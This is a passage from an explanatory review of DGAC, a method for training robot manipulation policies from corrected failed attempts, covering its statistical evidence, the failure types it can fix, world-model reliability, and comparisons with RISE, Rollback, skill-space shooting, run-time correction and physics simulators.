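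Current advice is to run many more trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 per task for claims about individual tasks, because with 10 trials the uncertainty is about 30 percentage points either way when a policy succeeds half the time. With 15 trials, it is still about 23 points. Abuelsamen also puts the number at about 100 trials for measuring a single success rate to within 10 points, and Arkhangelskiy calculates that getting within 5 points takes about 380.

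Comparing two policies can take fewer trials if both start from the same scenes. Abuelsamen estimates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference. Smaller differences take many more trials, and *Physical AI* gives about 356 per policy for telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one.

By these standards, the 75 Stretch trials per method are about enough to detect the preprint's large differences, such as the lead over RECAP, but far too few to detect the small ones. The scores for individual tasks are only rough estimates.

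Chen and colleagues ran few trials per comparison partly by choice. They ran well over 1,500 real-world trials in total. A team at the Toyota Research Institute ran a similar number, about 1,800, for *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), but did 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition. Chen and colleagues instead tested many versions of their system with a few trials each. This helped show which parts of the system matter, but it left the closest comparison, with RISE, unresolved.

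More informative scores would also have helped. Each task in the preprint has a list of subgoals, such as grasping a sock or closing the drawer, so the researchers could have recorded how many the robot completed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) tested an evaluation method that uses such partial scores and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. This method needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard ones. At best, the number of trials per method needed to compare DGAC with RISE would fall from 280 to about 84, nine more than Chen and colleagues ran.

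### What the intervals leave out

Confidence intervals only account for luck in the trials. They assume every policy faced the same conditions, which is hard to arrange with real robots. When Arkhangelskiy moved a camera and a container from opposite sides of the workspace to the same side, one policy's completion rate changed by 22 points, more than twice DGAC's lead over RISE.

The Toyota team guarded against such effects by running the policies in random order, matching the starting scene to a reference image, and not telling the evaluators which policy they were testing. Chen and colleagues describe their trials as independent but don't report any of these precautions. Most of their success criteria require little judgment, such as whether a ball lands in the box. The wiping task, on which DGAC scored highest, requires more because someone has to decide whether the stain is "sufficiently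 removed".

Training also involves chance, and repeating the whole process would produce different attempts and corrections. The Toyota team notes that its own uncertainty estimates leave out this kind of randomness because they describe one trained policy, not the method that produced it. Chen and colleagues report no repeat runs, so it is unknown how much their results would vary.

Suppose that repeating the process typically moved a policy's true success rate by five points in either direction (an invented figure). In an experiment of this size, two equally good methods would then typically differ by nearly 10 points, about the same as the gap between DGAC and RISE. They would differ by as much as 24 points, the gap between DGAC and RECAP, only about 2% of the time. The overall rise of 41 points would hardly be in doubt.

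DGAC without its corrections is nearly the same method as RECAP without human corrections, and the two scored 47 and 46 out of 75. This suggests that the variation may not be huge, though the similar scores could also be a coincidence.

The trials also cover only the tasks and kinds of variation the robot trained on. The socks change colour and position, but the robot never has to put away a shirt or work in an unfamiliar kitchen. Abuelsamen cites a benchmark on which changing a single aspect of the scene reduced success by between a third and a half. The 81% success rate in these seven scenes therefore does not estimate how often the robot would succeed in someone's home. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) criticizes the field for reporting success rates with little description of the test conditions. Chen and colleagues do better by describing the starting scene and success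 criterion for every task.

All of these results come from one group of researchers. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have released their code, and no other group seems to have published a replication. The code would let others check how carefully the researchers set up the competing methods. A replication would be more valuable and could be fairly small. Another laboratory could rerun just DGAC, RISE and RECAP on two or three tasks, with 100 trials each and several training runs per method.

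## Which failures can be corrected

DGAC depends on failed attempts being near misses, so Chen and colleagues checked how many are. Two annotators judged how far each of 37 failed rollouts had gone wrong at the moment of the error. They labeled 14 failures as local, 15 as medium and 8 as unrecoverable.

A local failure is a small deviation, such as a gripper closing slightly to the left of a drink. A medium failure is a larger deviation from which the robot could still recover. An unrecoverable failure is one the robot can't correct, such as a drink rolling off the counter. The boundary between local and medium failures averaged about 3 cm. It presumably varies between objects, since a gripper that is 3 cm off can still pick up a sock but will miss the button on a rice cooker.

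| Type of failure | Rollouts | Rollouts that contributed corrections | Share of frames used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 14 | 14 | 55% |
| Medium | 15 | 10 | 24% |
| Unrecoverable | 8 | 3 | 18% |

DGAC covers local failures well. Medium failures are the bigger missed opportunity. They were the largest group and the robot could have recovered from them, but a third contributed nothing.

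DGAC is also much worse at telling medium failures from unrecoverable ones than at picking out local ones. It used similar shares of frames from the two groups, 24% and 18%, and the difference between 10 of 15 rollouts and 3 of 8 could easily be luck. This makes sense because DGAC checks whether a state resembles a past success, which is only a rough guide to whether the robot can still recover.

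Local failures were 38% of these 37 failures, but the failure rate on the Stretch tasks fell by 59% in the first round, from 58.7% to 24.0%. If the 37 are typical of that round, the policy must have learned to avoid some of the larger errors too. Some of the drop came from training on the successes, and some probably came from corrections at states before the error happened.

### Why large deviations find no match

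DGAC makes a correction only when it finds a similar enough state in a successful attempt, and successful attempts rarely pass through bad states. In the first round, a task has 25 demonstrations and about 8 successful rollouts to search. The operator seldom puts the gripper far from the drink during demonstrations, so a match for a large error usually has to come from a rollout in which the robot made a large error and recovered by itself.

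Rollouts in which the robot recovers from a large error are scarce. In a hypothetical example, if the robot makes a large error in 8 of its 20 attempts and recovers from 10% of those errors, the pool would contain less than one recovery on average. More rounds may not help much, because a better policy makes fewer large errors and so has fewer to recover from.

Looser thresholds would give DGAC more matches, but the extra references would be less like the failed scene. The policy would then blend its action with one meant for a quite different situation.

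### Hopeless states that pass the checks

The robot cannot recover from some states that pass every check. These states make up 6.95% of the corrections used for training. A likely example is a drink just out of reach.

A bad correction does little harm in the hopeless state, because every other action would have failed too, but it can do harm when the policy generalizes from it. If the sample shows the gripper closing on a drink it can't reach, the policy may learn to close the gripper too early in similar scenes where reaching further would have worked.

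A false acceptance can also push out a good sample, because only a fixed share of chunks get the positive label.

These cases are probably a minority of the bad corrections, since more than a third of the highest-ranked candidates failed when the robot tried them. The policy can evidently tolerate some bad corrections, since its success rate rose a lot even with all of them in the training data.

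### Recoveries that take several movements

Each correction covers one chunk of 30 steps. If the robot is holding the drink crookedly, it may need to put the drink down, back away and grip it again, which may not fit into one chunk.

The first movement of such a recovery can look like a step backwards because it leaves the gripper empty. DGAC will choose that movement only if the value model scores an empty gripper beside an upright drink higher than a gripper holding a crooked drink. The value model can learn this because it trains on how attempts ended, but it needs examples of attempts that reached this state and then succeeded.

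DGAC also can't add the second movement, because it only corrects states that the robot reached. The robot never put the drink down, so no recording continues from that point. If the policy learns the first movement, the robot may put the drink down in the next round and get stuck there, which would give DGAC a new state to correct. Each further movement could take another round, and Chen and colleagues ran only two rounds.

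*RESETTLE* (2026) describes a related method that retrieves references to correct a robot while it is running, and some of its failures are of this kind. In several unsuccessful attempts, the robot had an unintended grasp or made things worse by touching the object. Repeated local corrections did not resolve some of these situations, so *RESETTLE* proposes planning the release and the new grasp explicitly. Chen and colleagues likewise suggest predicting further ahead and planning in stages. Their models may also need more varied practice data for this, since the robot's own practice mainly covers simple contacts.

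### A task the robot has never completed

DGAC can make corrections even if the robot fails all 20 attempts at a new task, because the pool of successes starts with the demonstrations. If the robot always misses the microwave's handle by two centimetres, a demonstration should provide a close match, and the correction may well work. The next round would show what goes wrong once the door is open. If the robot always fails at several stages of a task, it might need a round for each stage.

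The value model would probably be less reliable in this situation. Every demonstration would be a success and every rollout a failure, so any difference between the operator's recordings and the robot's would predict the outcome perfectly. The value model's input includes the recent movement of points in the scene, so it could learn to associate smooth, quick movement with success and hesitant movement with failure, regardless of what happens to the drink.

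If the value model learned to tell the two kinds of recording apart, it could give two nearly identical scenes very different scores, and DGAC would then reject the match.

Nobody has tested DGAC with a starting policy that never succeeds. The weakest starting policy in the study, on the sweeping task, already succeeded in 4 of 15 trials. Without any demonstrations, the pool of successful examples would be empty until the robot succeeded by luck, and DGAC would make no corrections until then. DGAC can improve a skill that a person has shown the robot, but it is unlikely to discover a new one.

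### Do the predictions follow the actions?

Even with a good reference, DGAC needs its dynamics model to predict what a new action would do. A model trained mostly on successes could instead learn that a drink usually gets lifted once a gripper is near it, and predict a lift almost regardless of the action.

*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, published in August by a different group (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested six video world models. It gave each model a starting scene and 32 actions, ran the same actions from the same start in a simulator, and compared the paths of the robot's hands in the two videos. Some actions came directly from demonstrations, and others were demonstrated actions that had been moved to a different scene or slightly altered. The rest were chosen by a learned policy or sampled from the wider range of movements the robot could make. There were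 1,750 tests across 50 tasks.

All six models, which had trained on demonstrations, did worse on the other actions. The error in the hands' paths rose by 10 to 35 millimetres, in a measure that combines position and rotation. The share of videos with visible defects, such as a distorted arm, rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Path errors of this size would matter for DGAC, because the boundary between its local and medium failures is at only about 30 millimetres.

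In one simulated case, a policy's actions failed to lift a container and pour out its contents, but the world model predicted that they would succeed. DGAC would give a prediction like this a high value and might choose the useless action as its correction.

Chen, Liu and colleagues also found that training on predicted attempts can make a policy much worse. On another simulated task, success fell from 59% to 46% after one round and to 14% after two. They suspected the predictions were unreliable, so they added two filters, one for progress on the task and one for whether the predicted motion matched the actions. The filters removed more than 80% of the predicted attempts. On the container task, policies trained with the filters improved, though by only 5 points with one of the two world models tested.

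DGAC has no equivalent of the second filter. Its dynamics model predicts how points in the scene move, so DGAC could probably add one by checking that the predicted points on the gripper follow the commanded path. But this check wouldn't catch a prediction in which the gripper moves correctly and the drink wrongly moves with it.

### How much of this applies to DGAC

Part of the problem clearly applies to DGAC, because it also uses its model to predict the results of actions that nobody has executed, and its human videos contain very few failures. Keeping predictions short doesn't remove the risk, because the 32-step predictions in the test were about as long as DGAC's.

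A wrong prediction should do less damage in DGAC, though. The policy that fell to 14% trained on imagined images as well as actions, and errors could build up within each imagined attempt. DGAC predicts one chunk from a recorded state and trains the policy on the real image from that state, so only the action can be wrong. Blurred arms and vanishing grippers are also mostly a problem for models that generate video.

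Predicting image features doesn't solve the underlying problem. *ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined models that predict features, including one that uses DINO features as DGAC does. The researchers trained a small network to work out the action from the features before and after it. For some models, the network easily recovered the action from predicted features but failed on features from real images. Those models' predictions depended on the action, but not in the way real features do. Across three simulated tasks, how well the action could be recovered from real features was a much better guide to planning success than the usual prediction error.

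DGAC has one clear advantage over the models that did badly in the August test because its dynamics model also trains on the robot's own attempts, including failures. When Chen, Liu and colleagues added other kinds of action to the training data, path errors fell for all six models. In a separate test, they added one kind at a time. The error fell by 35% in total, and the largest drop came from adding attempts by a learned policy. They added these attempts last, so the order may have affected the size of that drop.

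In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapted a video model to a real Franka arm using only successes, and found that it often predicted success for attempts that had failed. For 65 of 71 failed attempts to move a cup, its prediction was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. This measure probably exaggerates the problem, because on a smaller set it counted 13 of 15 predictions as successes, while human raters counted 8. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this tendency to predict success optimism bias. They found it widespread among the 12 model configurations they tested, and think the shortage of failures in training data is a likely cause.

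In simulation, Xu and colleagues compared two ways of adding 140 failures to the training data. One used a policy's own failed attempts, the kind DGAC has. The other altered the actions partway through successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip, and ran the altered versions to see what happened. They then measured how much higher the model scored successful actions than failing ones.

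| Failures added to training | Average gap between successful and failing actions |
|---|---|
| None beyond the official data | 0.003 |
| The policy's own failures | 0.014 |
| Altered demonstrations | 0.124 |

A likely reason is that a policy's own attempt shows only one action from each state. A model can fit that data by learning that certain scenes end badly, without learning which action would have changed the outcome. An altered demonstration starts the same way as a successful one, so only the action can explain why they end differently.

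The comparison favours altered demonstrations because Xu and colleagues made the test failures the same way. They don't conclude that a policy's own failures are useless in general. They also did not establish that using their improved models to choose the best of several actions helps, so better failure prediction may not lead to better corrections.

The test on 30 failed states is again the best evidence that DGAC's predictions depend on the action. The highest-ranked candidates worked far more often than the lowest-ranked. All the candidates for a given failure start from the same state, so if the dynamics model's predictions didn't depend on the action, they would be much the same for every candidate and the ranking would be close to random.

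That test also produced the kind of data that worked best for Xu and colleagues, with different actions from the same state and a known result for each. Training the dynamics model on more of this data might reduce the remaining errors, but a person would have to put the robot and the objects back into the failed state before each try.

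## Other ways for robots to learn from failed attempts

To learn from a failed attempt, a robot needs a better action to train on. DGAC creates one by blending the policy's responses to two scenes, and the robot trains on it without trying it. Other methods get the better action from a person, from the policy's own proposals, from a search through imagined futures or from a second real attempt. Their developers mostly tested them on different tasks, so a higher success rate doesn't show that one method is better than another.

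### Expert interventions

For π∗0.6, Amin and colleagues used a form of DAgger in which a person watches the robot, decides when to take over, and steers it out of trouble. The recorded intervention becomes training data.

An expert's correction has some advantages over one of DGAC's. The robot carries it out, so we can see whether it worked. It can take as long as necessary, so the operator can have the robot put down a crooked drink and grip it again, which may not fit into one DGAC correction. The operator also doesn't need a similar successful attempt to work from, so this approach can handle the larger errors that DGAC often skips.

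Amin and colleagues report that RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of their hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The trained robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. Chen and colleagues report no comparable long runs. RECAP's results don't show how much the interventions contributed, because it also learns from demonstrations and from the robot's own attempts. In the experiment with T-shirts and shorts, it did well without any interventions.

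Operator correction requires a skilled person's attention during every attempt, and it is limited by that person's own skill. *Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that three people throwing a ball into a bucket by hand succeeded 31.5% of the time on average, while people throwing through the robot succeeded only 16.5% of the time. An operator who succeeds that rarely can't provide many good corrections, so on a task like this the better action has to come from somewhere else.

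### Imagined rollouts

RISE, published in February 2026, moves most of the practice into a video model. It still starts with people, because Yang and colleagues first train the policy on demonstrations, real attempts and expert corrections. After that, the policy improves in a loop:

1. A computer picks a recorded state from the real data.
2. The policy proposes an action chunk, with its advantage label set to the best level.
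3. The video model predicts what the cameras would show, and a value model scores the prediction.
4. The policy trains on the proposed chunk, labeled with the advantage it actually earned.

The loop can continue from the predicted state for only one more chunk, because errors in generated video accumulate. Yang and colleagues report gains of more than 35 percentage points over earlier methods on brick sorting, 35 on closing a box and 45 on packing a backpack.

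RISE and DGAC both predict an outcome and then score it, but they consider different actions. RISE takes its candidate actions from the current policy alone, so they tend to repeat that policy's mistakes. DGAC uses a past success to steer its candidates away from those mistakes. However, it can only use a failure that resembles a success, whereas RISE can practise from any recorded state.

In the main comparison on the Stretch tasks, RISE used its own video model, so its score depended on that model's quality as well as on the method. In a fairer test added in the revised preprint, Chen and colleagues ran a RISE-style pipeline with the same models and rollouts as DGAC. It succeeded in 53 of 75 trials (70.7%), compared with 64 of 75 (85.3%) for DGAC. If the two approaches were equally good, a gap this large would appear about one time in twenty.

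This is borderline evidence that DGAC's way of finding corrections adds something beyond its models. The test can't show which part of the procedure matters, because the two pipelines differ in more than the use of a past success. For example, RISE trains on both weak and strong proposals, labeled accordingly, while DGAC keeps only the best candidate.

RISE with its own video model had 57 successes, four more than the RISE-style pipeline. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it is not evidence that the more compute-intensive video model helped.

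RISE's model makes 0.6 predictions a second, compared with 4 for DGAC, though only the first version of the preprint gives these speeds. If a round of improvement needed 20 candidates at each of 500 failed states, DGAC would take about 42 minutes to predict the outcomes, and RISE's model would take over four and a half hours. RISE's model is still fast for a video model. Yang and colleagues chose one that makes each prediction in under two seconds because a leading alternative took more than ten minutes.

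### Search from decision points

A world model can easily return to an earlier moment because its state is data in memory, whereas nobody can put a real robot and a falling drink back exactly where they were a second ago. Rollback, published in October 2026, makes heavy use of this ability to return to earlier moments.

Luo and colleagues start from a real attempt, successful or failed. At each boundary between action chunks, the policy generates alternative chunks. The world model simulates each alternative, with the policy choosing the later actions, until the attempt succeeds or reaches a length limit. A separate model then classifies the simulated attempt as a success or failure.

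Rollback uses Monte Carlo tree search because playing out every alternative from every decision point would take far too long. The Go program AlphaGo used the same technique to choose which moves to examine. The search scores each branch by adding its success rate so far to a bonus for rarely visited branches, then follows the branch with the highest score. It also searches more where two alternatives from the same point seem to lead to different results, because the policy can learn from those comparisons.

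The value *q* of a chunk is the share of the imagined continuations after it that succeeded. Rollback divides this by the value of the best alternative from the same point and turns the ratio into a label from 1 to 5:

label = min(5, 1 + ⌊5*q* / *q*_best⌋)

The brackets mean rounding down. Suppose three of four continuations succeed after the robot grips a block one way, and one of four succeeds after it grips the block another way. The two grips have values of 0.75 and 0.25, so their labels are 5 and 2. If all the alternatives get the same label, Rollback discards them. The policy then trains on the labels much as in RECAP.

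Luo and colleagues compared Rollback with a version of RISE that they rebuilt on the same world model. In block extraction, the robot removes wooden blocks from a tower without toppling it. In curling, it plays against a person, sliding small stones towards a target on a table.

| Task | Trials per method | RISE reproduction | Rollback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block extraction | 150 | 58.67% | 69.33% | 10.67 points |
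| Ball tossing | 90 | 28.89% | 40.00% | 11.11 points |
| Curling | 135 | 52.59% | 64.44% | 11.85 points |

Luck could plausibly explain the gap on any one of these tasks, but it is unlikely to explain all three. If the two methods were equally good, differences this large across all three tasks would appear in roughly 1 in 500 experiments. Luo and colleagues built the competing version themselves, which is a common reason for caution.

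In the ball-tossing task, the robot became better at tossing than the people who had taught it and people throwing by hand. Neither expert interventions nor DGAC's retrieved successes would obviously produce a robot that outperforms people.

Rollback needs far more computing than DGAC. It ran on 48 high-end GPUs for about eight hours, while one robot kept collecting real attempts. DGAC used two GPUs to fine-tune its models in each round. Like RISE, Rollback is also limited because all its alternatives come from the current policy. If none of the imagined continuations from a decision point succeeds, that point provides no training data.

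### Does a learned value model introduce bias?

Luo and colleagues argue that value models that score unfinished attempts add assumptions and may be biased. Rollback instead counts how often imagined attempts succeed. Its judge only has to recognize a finished task, which should be easier than estimating success halfway through. The objection applies to DGAC because it trains on whichever candidate gets the highest value.

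DGAC arguably needs a good ranking more than accurate values. If the value model scored every state in the microwave task 0.2 too high, DGAC would choose the same corrections. Bias does harm when it favours one candidate over another from the same state. The top-ranked candidates did far better than the lowest-ranked, both when the robot tried them from 30 failed states and when the policy trained on them, so any bias doesn't ruin the ranking.

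Rollback avoids using a value model, but it has to predict much further ahead. Luo and colleagues replayed the actions from eight failed attempts at block extraction in their world model. Over 150 to 275 frames, the pixel error in the last quarter of each replay was 1.7 times the error in the first quarter. DGAC predicts only 30 steps, whereas judging an early correction in the socks task as Rollback does would require the world model to predict the robot putting away both socks and closing the drawer. Yang and colleagues give this as their reason for using a value model.

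Rollback's judge is also a learned model, and it could be wrong. It correctly reported no successes in 40 replays of those eight failures, but those replays used actions the robot had taken. A search generates many new attempts, and the judge may classify some failed ones as successes.

One of Luo and colleagues' experiments also weakens the objection. They tested a version of Rollback that labeled each chunk using a single imagined attempt instead of the average over many. This version had no learned value model either, but it succeeded in only 59.3% of block-extraction trials, almost the same as the RISE reproduction, which had one. Removing the value model was therefore not enough by itself, and most of the benefit on that task seems to come from averaging over many imagined attempts.

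The objection is still partly valid, because about 7% of the corrections DGAC trained on came from states the robot couldn't recover from, and a value model that could reliably detect such states would have helped to exclude them. On balance, the evidence supports using a learned value model to choose between short corrections, but not trusting the values it predicts.

### Real retries with taught skills

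*Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (Rui, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) uses no imagined outcomes. When the robot is about to fail, it stops and immediately tries something else.

People first divide each task into stages and demonstrate a short skill for each one, such as opening a drawer. While the robot attempts the whole task, a failure detector checks the current image and the actions the policy is about to take. If failure looks likely, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model from Google, identifies the stage that needs repair. The matching skill then takes over from wherever the robot is. Gemini checks the result, and the policy resumes if the repair worked. The robot gets up to three retries in each attempt. The policy later trains only on repairs that Gemini accepted, in attempts that went on to complete the task.

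This method avoids two limits of DGAC. Bad corrections mostly stay out of the training data because the robot tries corrections before training on them. It can also attempt a correction without first finding a recorded success that resembles the failure.

It can even improve a policy that never succeeds, which nobody has tested with DGAC. In one task, the robot had to open a drawer, put a roll of tape inside and close it. The first policy failed all 20 test attempts. After one round of repairs and retraining, it succeeded 7 times out of 20 without any help, and a later version succeeded 12 times. A reinforcement learning method, which learned by trial and error and earned a reward only for completing the task, never succeeded more than twice.

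Rui and colleagues also tested whether people's time would be better spent recording more demonstrations of the whole task. They matched the total length of the new demonstrations to that of the repairs.

| Task | Measure | More demonstrations | Skill repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking three cubes | Complete successes | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Drawer | Complete successes | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Making coffee | Average progress | 46.3% | 71.3% |
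| Sweeping | Average progress | 63.1% | 83.8% |

The differences on the first two tasks amount to one or two attempts, so they mean little. The differences on coffee and sweeping are larger than the reported uncertainty, although each method had only one training run per task. These larger differences fit the theory behind DAgger that a correction helps more in a state where the policy does poorly than in one where it already does well.

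The skills repaired between 70% and 77% of the failures the detector had correctly identified. Rui and colleagues calculate that three tries would fix at least 97%, but this assumes that each try is equally likely to succeed, whatever happened in the earlier ones. If the first try failed because the tape had rolled out of reach, the second will probably fail too.

DGAC requires less human work before a task begins. It needs 25 demonstrations of the whole task, while skill-space shooting needs those plus a set for every stage and labeled attempts to train the detector. Reusing skills reduces that work. With ten demonstrations of picking up a sponge, a skill already trained to pick up cubes succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 5% for one trained without the cube data. Skill-space shooting also used more robot time, with 21 to 81 attempts per round for at least four rounds. Some mistakes,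 such as pouring coffee over the table, can't be fixed by trying again, but a computer can still calculate afterwards what the robot should have done.

### Correction while the robot is running

A robot's actions can also be corrected during an attempt, without retraining its policy. Latent Policy Barrier (LPB), one of the methods Chen and colleagues compared with DGAC, treats the states in expert demonstrations as safe. When the robot drifts away from those states, LPB uses a dynamics model to adjust the policy's next action so that the robot moves back towards them.

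This rule is sensible when the gripper is slightly out of place, but *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it equates staying near the demonstrations with success. A robot that needs to put down a crooked drink and start again may have to move further from what the operator showed it. Chen and colleagues likewise judge that LPB mainly supports small, local corrections.

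Crosby and colleagues' own method, published in October, uses predicted progress instead. A value function monitors the robot, and when progress stalls, a planner tests many action sequences in a small world model. The robot carries out the first few actions of the best sequence, and then the original policy takes over again. The planner doesn't need access to the policy's internals, so it could help a robot whose manufacturer keeps them secret. LPB does need that access because it changes how the policy generates its actions.

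The method has to plan quickly, in rounds of 108 milliseconds, which leaves no time for the kind of slow search that DGAC does after the attempt. But it can respond to what happens during the correction. If the drink slips further, for example, the planner can try again from the new state.

Crosby and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated tasks, with 300 pairs of trials for each. Both trials in a pair used the same starting scene and random numbers, so they were identical until the planner first intervened. Success rose from 72.6% to 81.5% over the 3,000 pairs. The interventions rescued 369 attempts that would have failed and broke 102 that would have succeeded. Because the pairs were so closely matched, the improvement is almost certainly real. Chen and colleagues ran 75 trials per method, which is too few for that level of certainty.

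The 102 broken attempts show the risk of acting on predictions immediately. The planner intervened in 16% of the attempts that would have succeeded, and caused nearly three in ten of those to fail. In one task, the world model wrongly predicted that the gripper had grasped a thin wine bottle, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over. A similar error in DGAC would put a bad example in the training data, where better examples might outweigh it.

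The method also helped a real Franka arm open a lunchbox. The policy succeeded in 40% of 120 trials by itself and in 60% of 50 trials with the monitor and planner. The monitor detected every failure in those 50 trials. The robot still failed in 20 of the 34 trials where the planner stepped in, so finding a good correction was harder than noticing that one was needed.

One of the simulated tests supports Luo and colleagues' worry about value models. On four of the tasks, Crosby and colleagues replaced their value function with the kind that RECAP uses. Success fell from 80.9% to 67.8%, barely above the 65.2% that the policy achieved without help. They think the replacement could still detect failures well but was much worse at guiding the search for a better action. DGAC's value model learns differently, so it may not have this problem.

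Correction at run time and retraining can work together. When Crosby and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on its own successes and then added their planner, the average on the four tasks rose slightly further, from 78.2% to 79.8%. Performance improved a lot on one task but fell on another, so combining the two doesn't always help.

### The case for conventional simulators

The methods above that predict outcomes all use learned models. Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects a different approach to prevail. He thinks laboratories will train large robot models by imitation on as much data as they can get, then improve them by reinforcement learning in conventional physics simulators built to match real scenes.

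Vedder bases his argument on the history of language models. Chatbots trained only to imitate text were often confidently wrong. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made them much more reliable, and laboratories now use most of their training compute for it. Vedder thinks robot models have a similar reliability problem. Like Chen and colleagues, he considers it untenable for people to correct robots by hand on every new task, but he favors a different solution.

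Conventional simulators have advantages for learning from failure because they can return to the moment before a bad grasp as often as needed, try thousands of alternatives, and check each result. DGAC's dynamics model might also predict that a drink gets lifted just because successful grasps were common in its training data. Simulators avoid this error because they calculate contact from the shapes and positions of the objects.

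Making the simulation match the real world is difficult. Luo and colleagues note that people write a physics engine's rules by hand, and that measurements from a real robot can only adjust the settings within those rules. A learned model can train on whatever the robot records. This difference probably matters more for a sock or a wet sponge than for a rigid box.

Training in simulation has had mixed results so far. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, describes how the company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and transferred the result unchanged to a real robot, but he says the strategy works less well for many other tasks. In July, World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) reported that policies trained entirely in simulation had transferred directly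 to several kinds of robot and task. The company builds its simulated scenes partly with learned world models, so the two approaches may be less separate than Vedder suggests.

The language-model analogy also overlooks that a computer can check a mathematical answer exactly, while success in a simulated kitchen matters only if the real drink behaves like the simulated one. Vedder may still be right about large general-purpose models, whose developers can afford to build thousands of accurate scenes. For a laboratory with one robot, 25 demonstrations and a task involving socks, learning from 40 real attempts could well be easier than building a simulator good enough to replace them.
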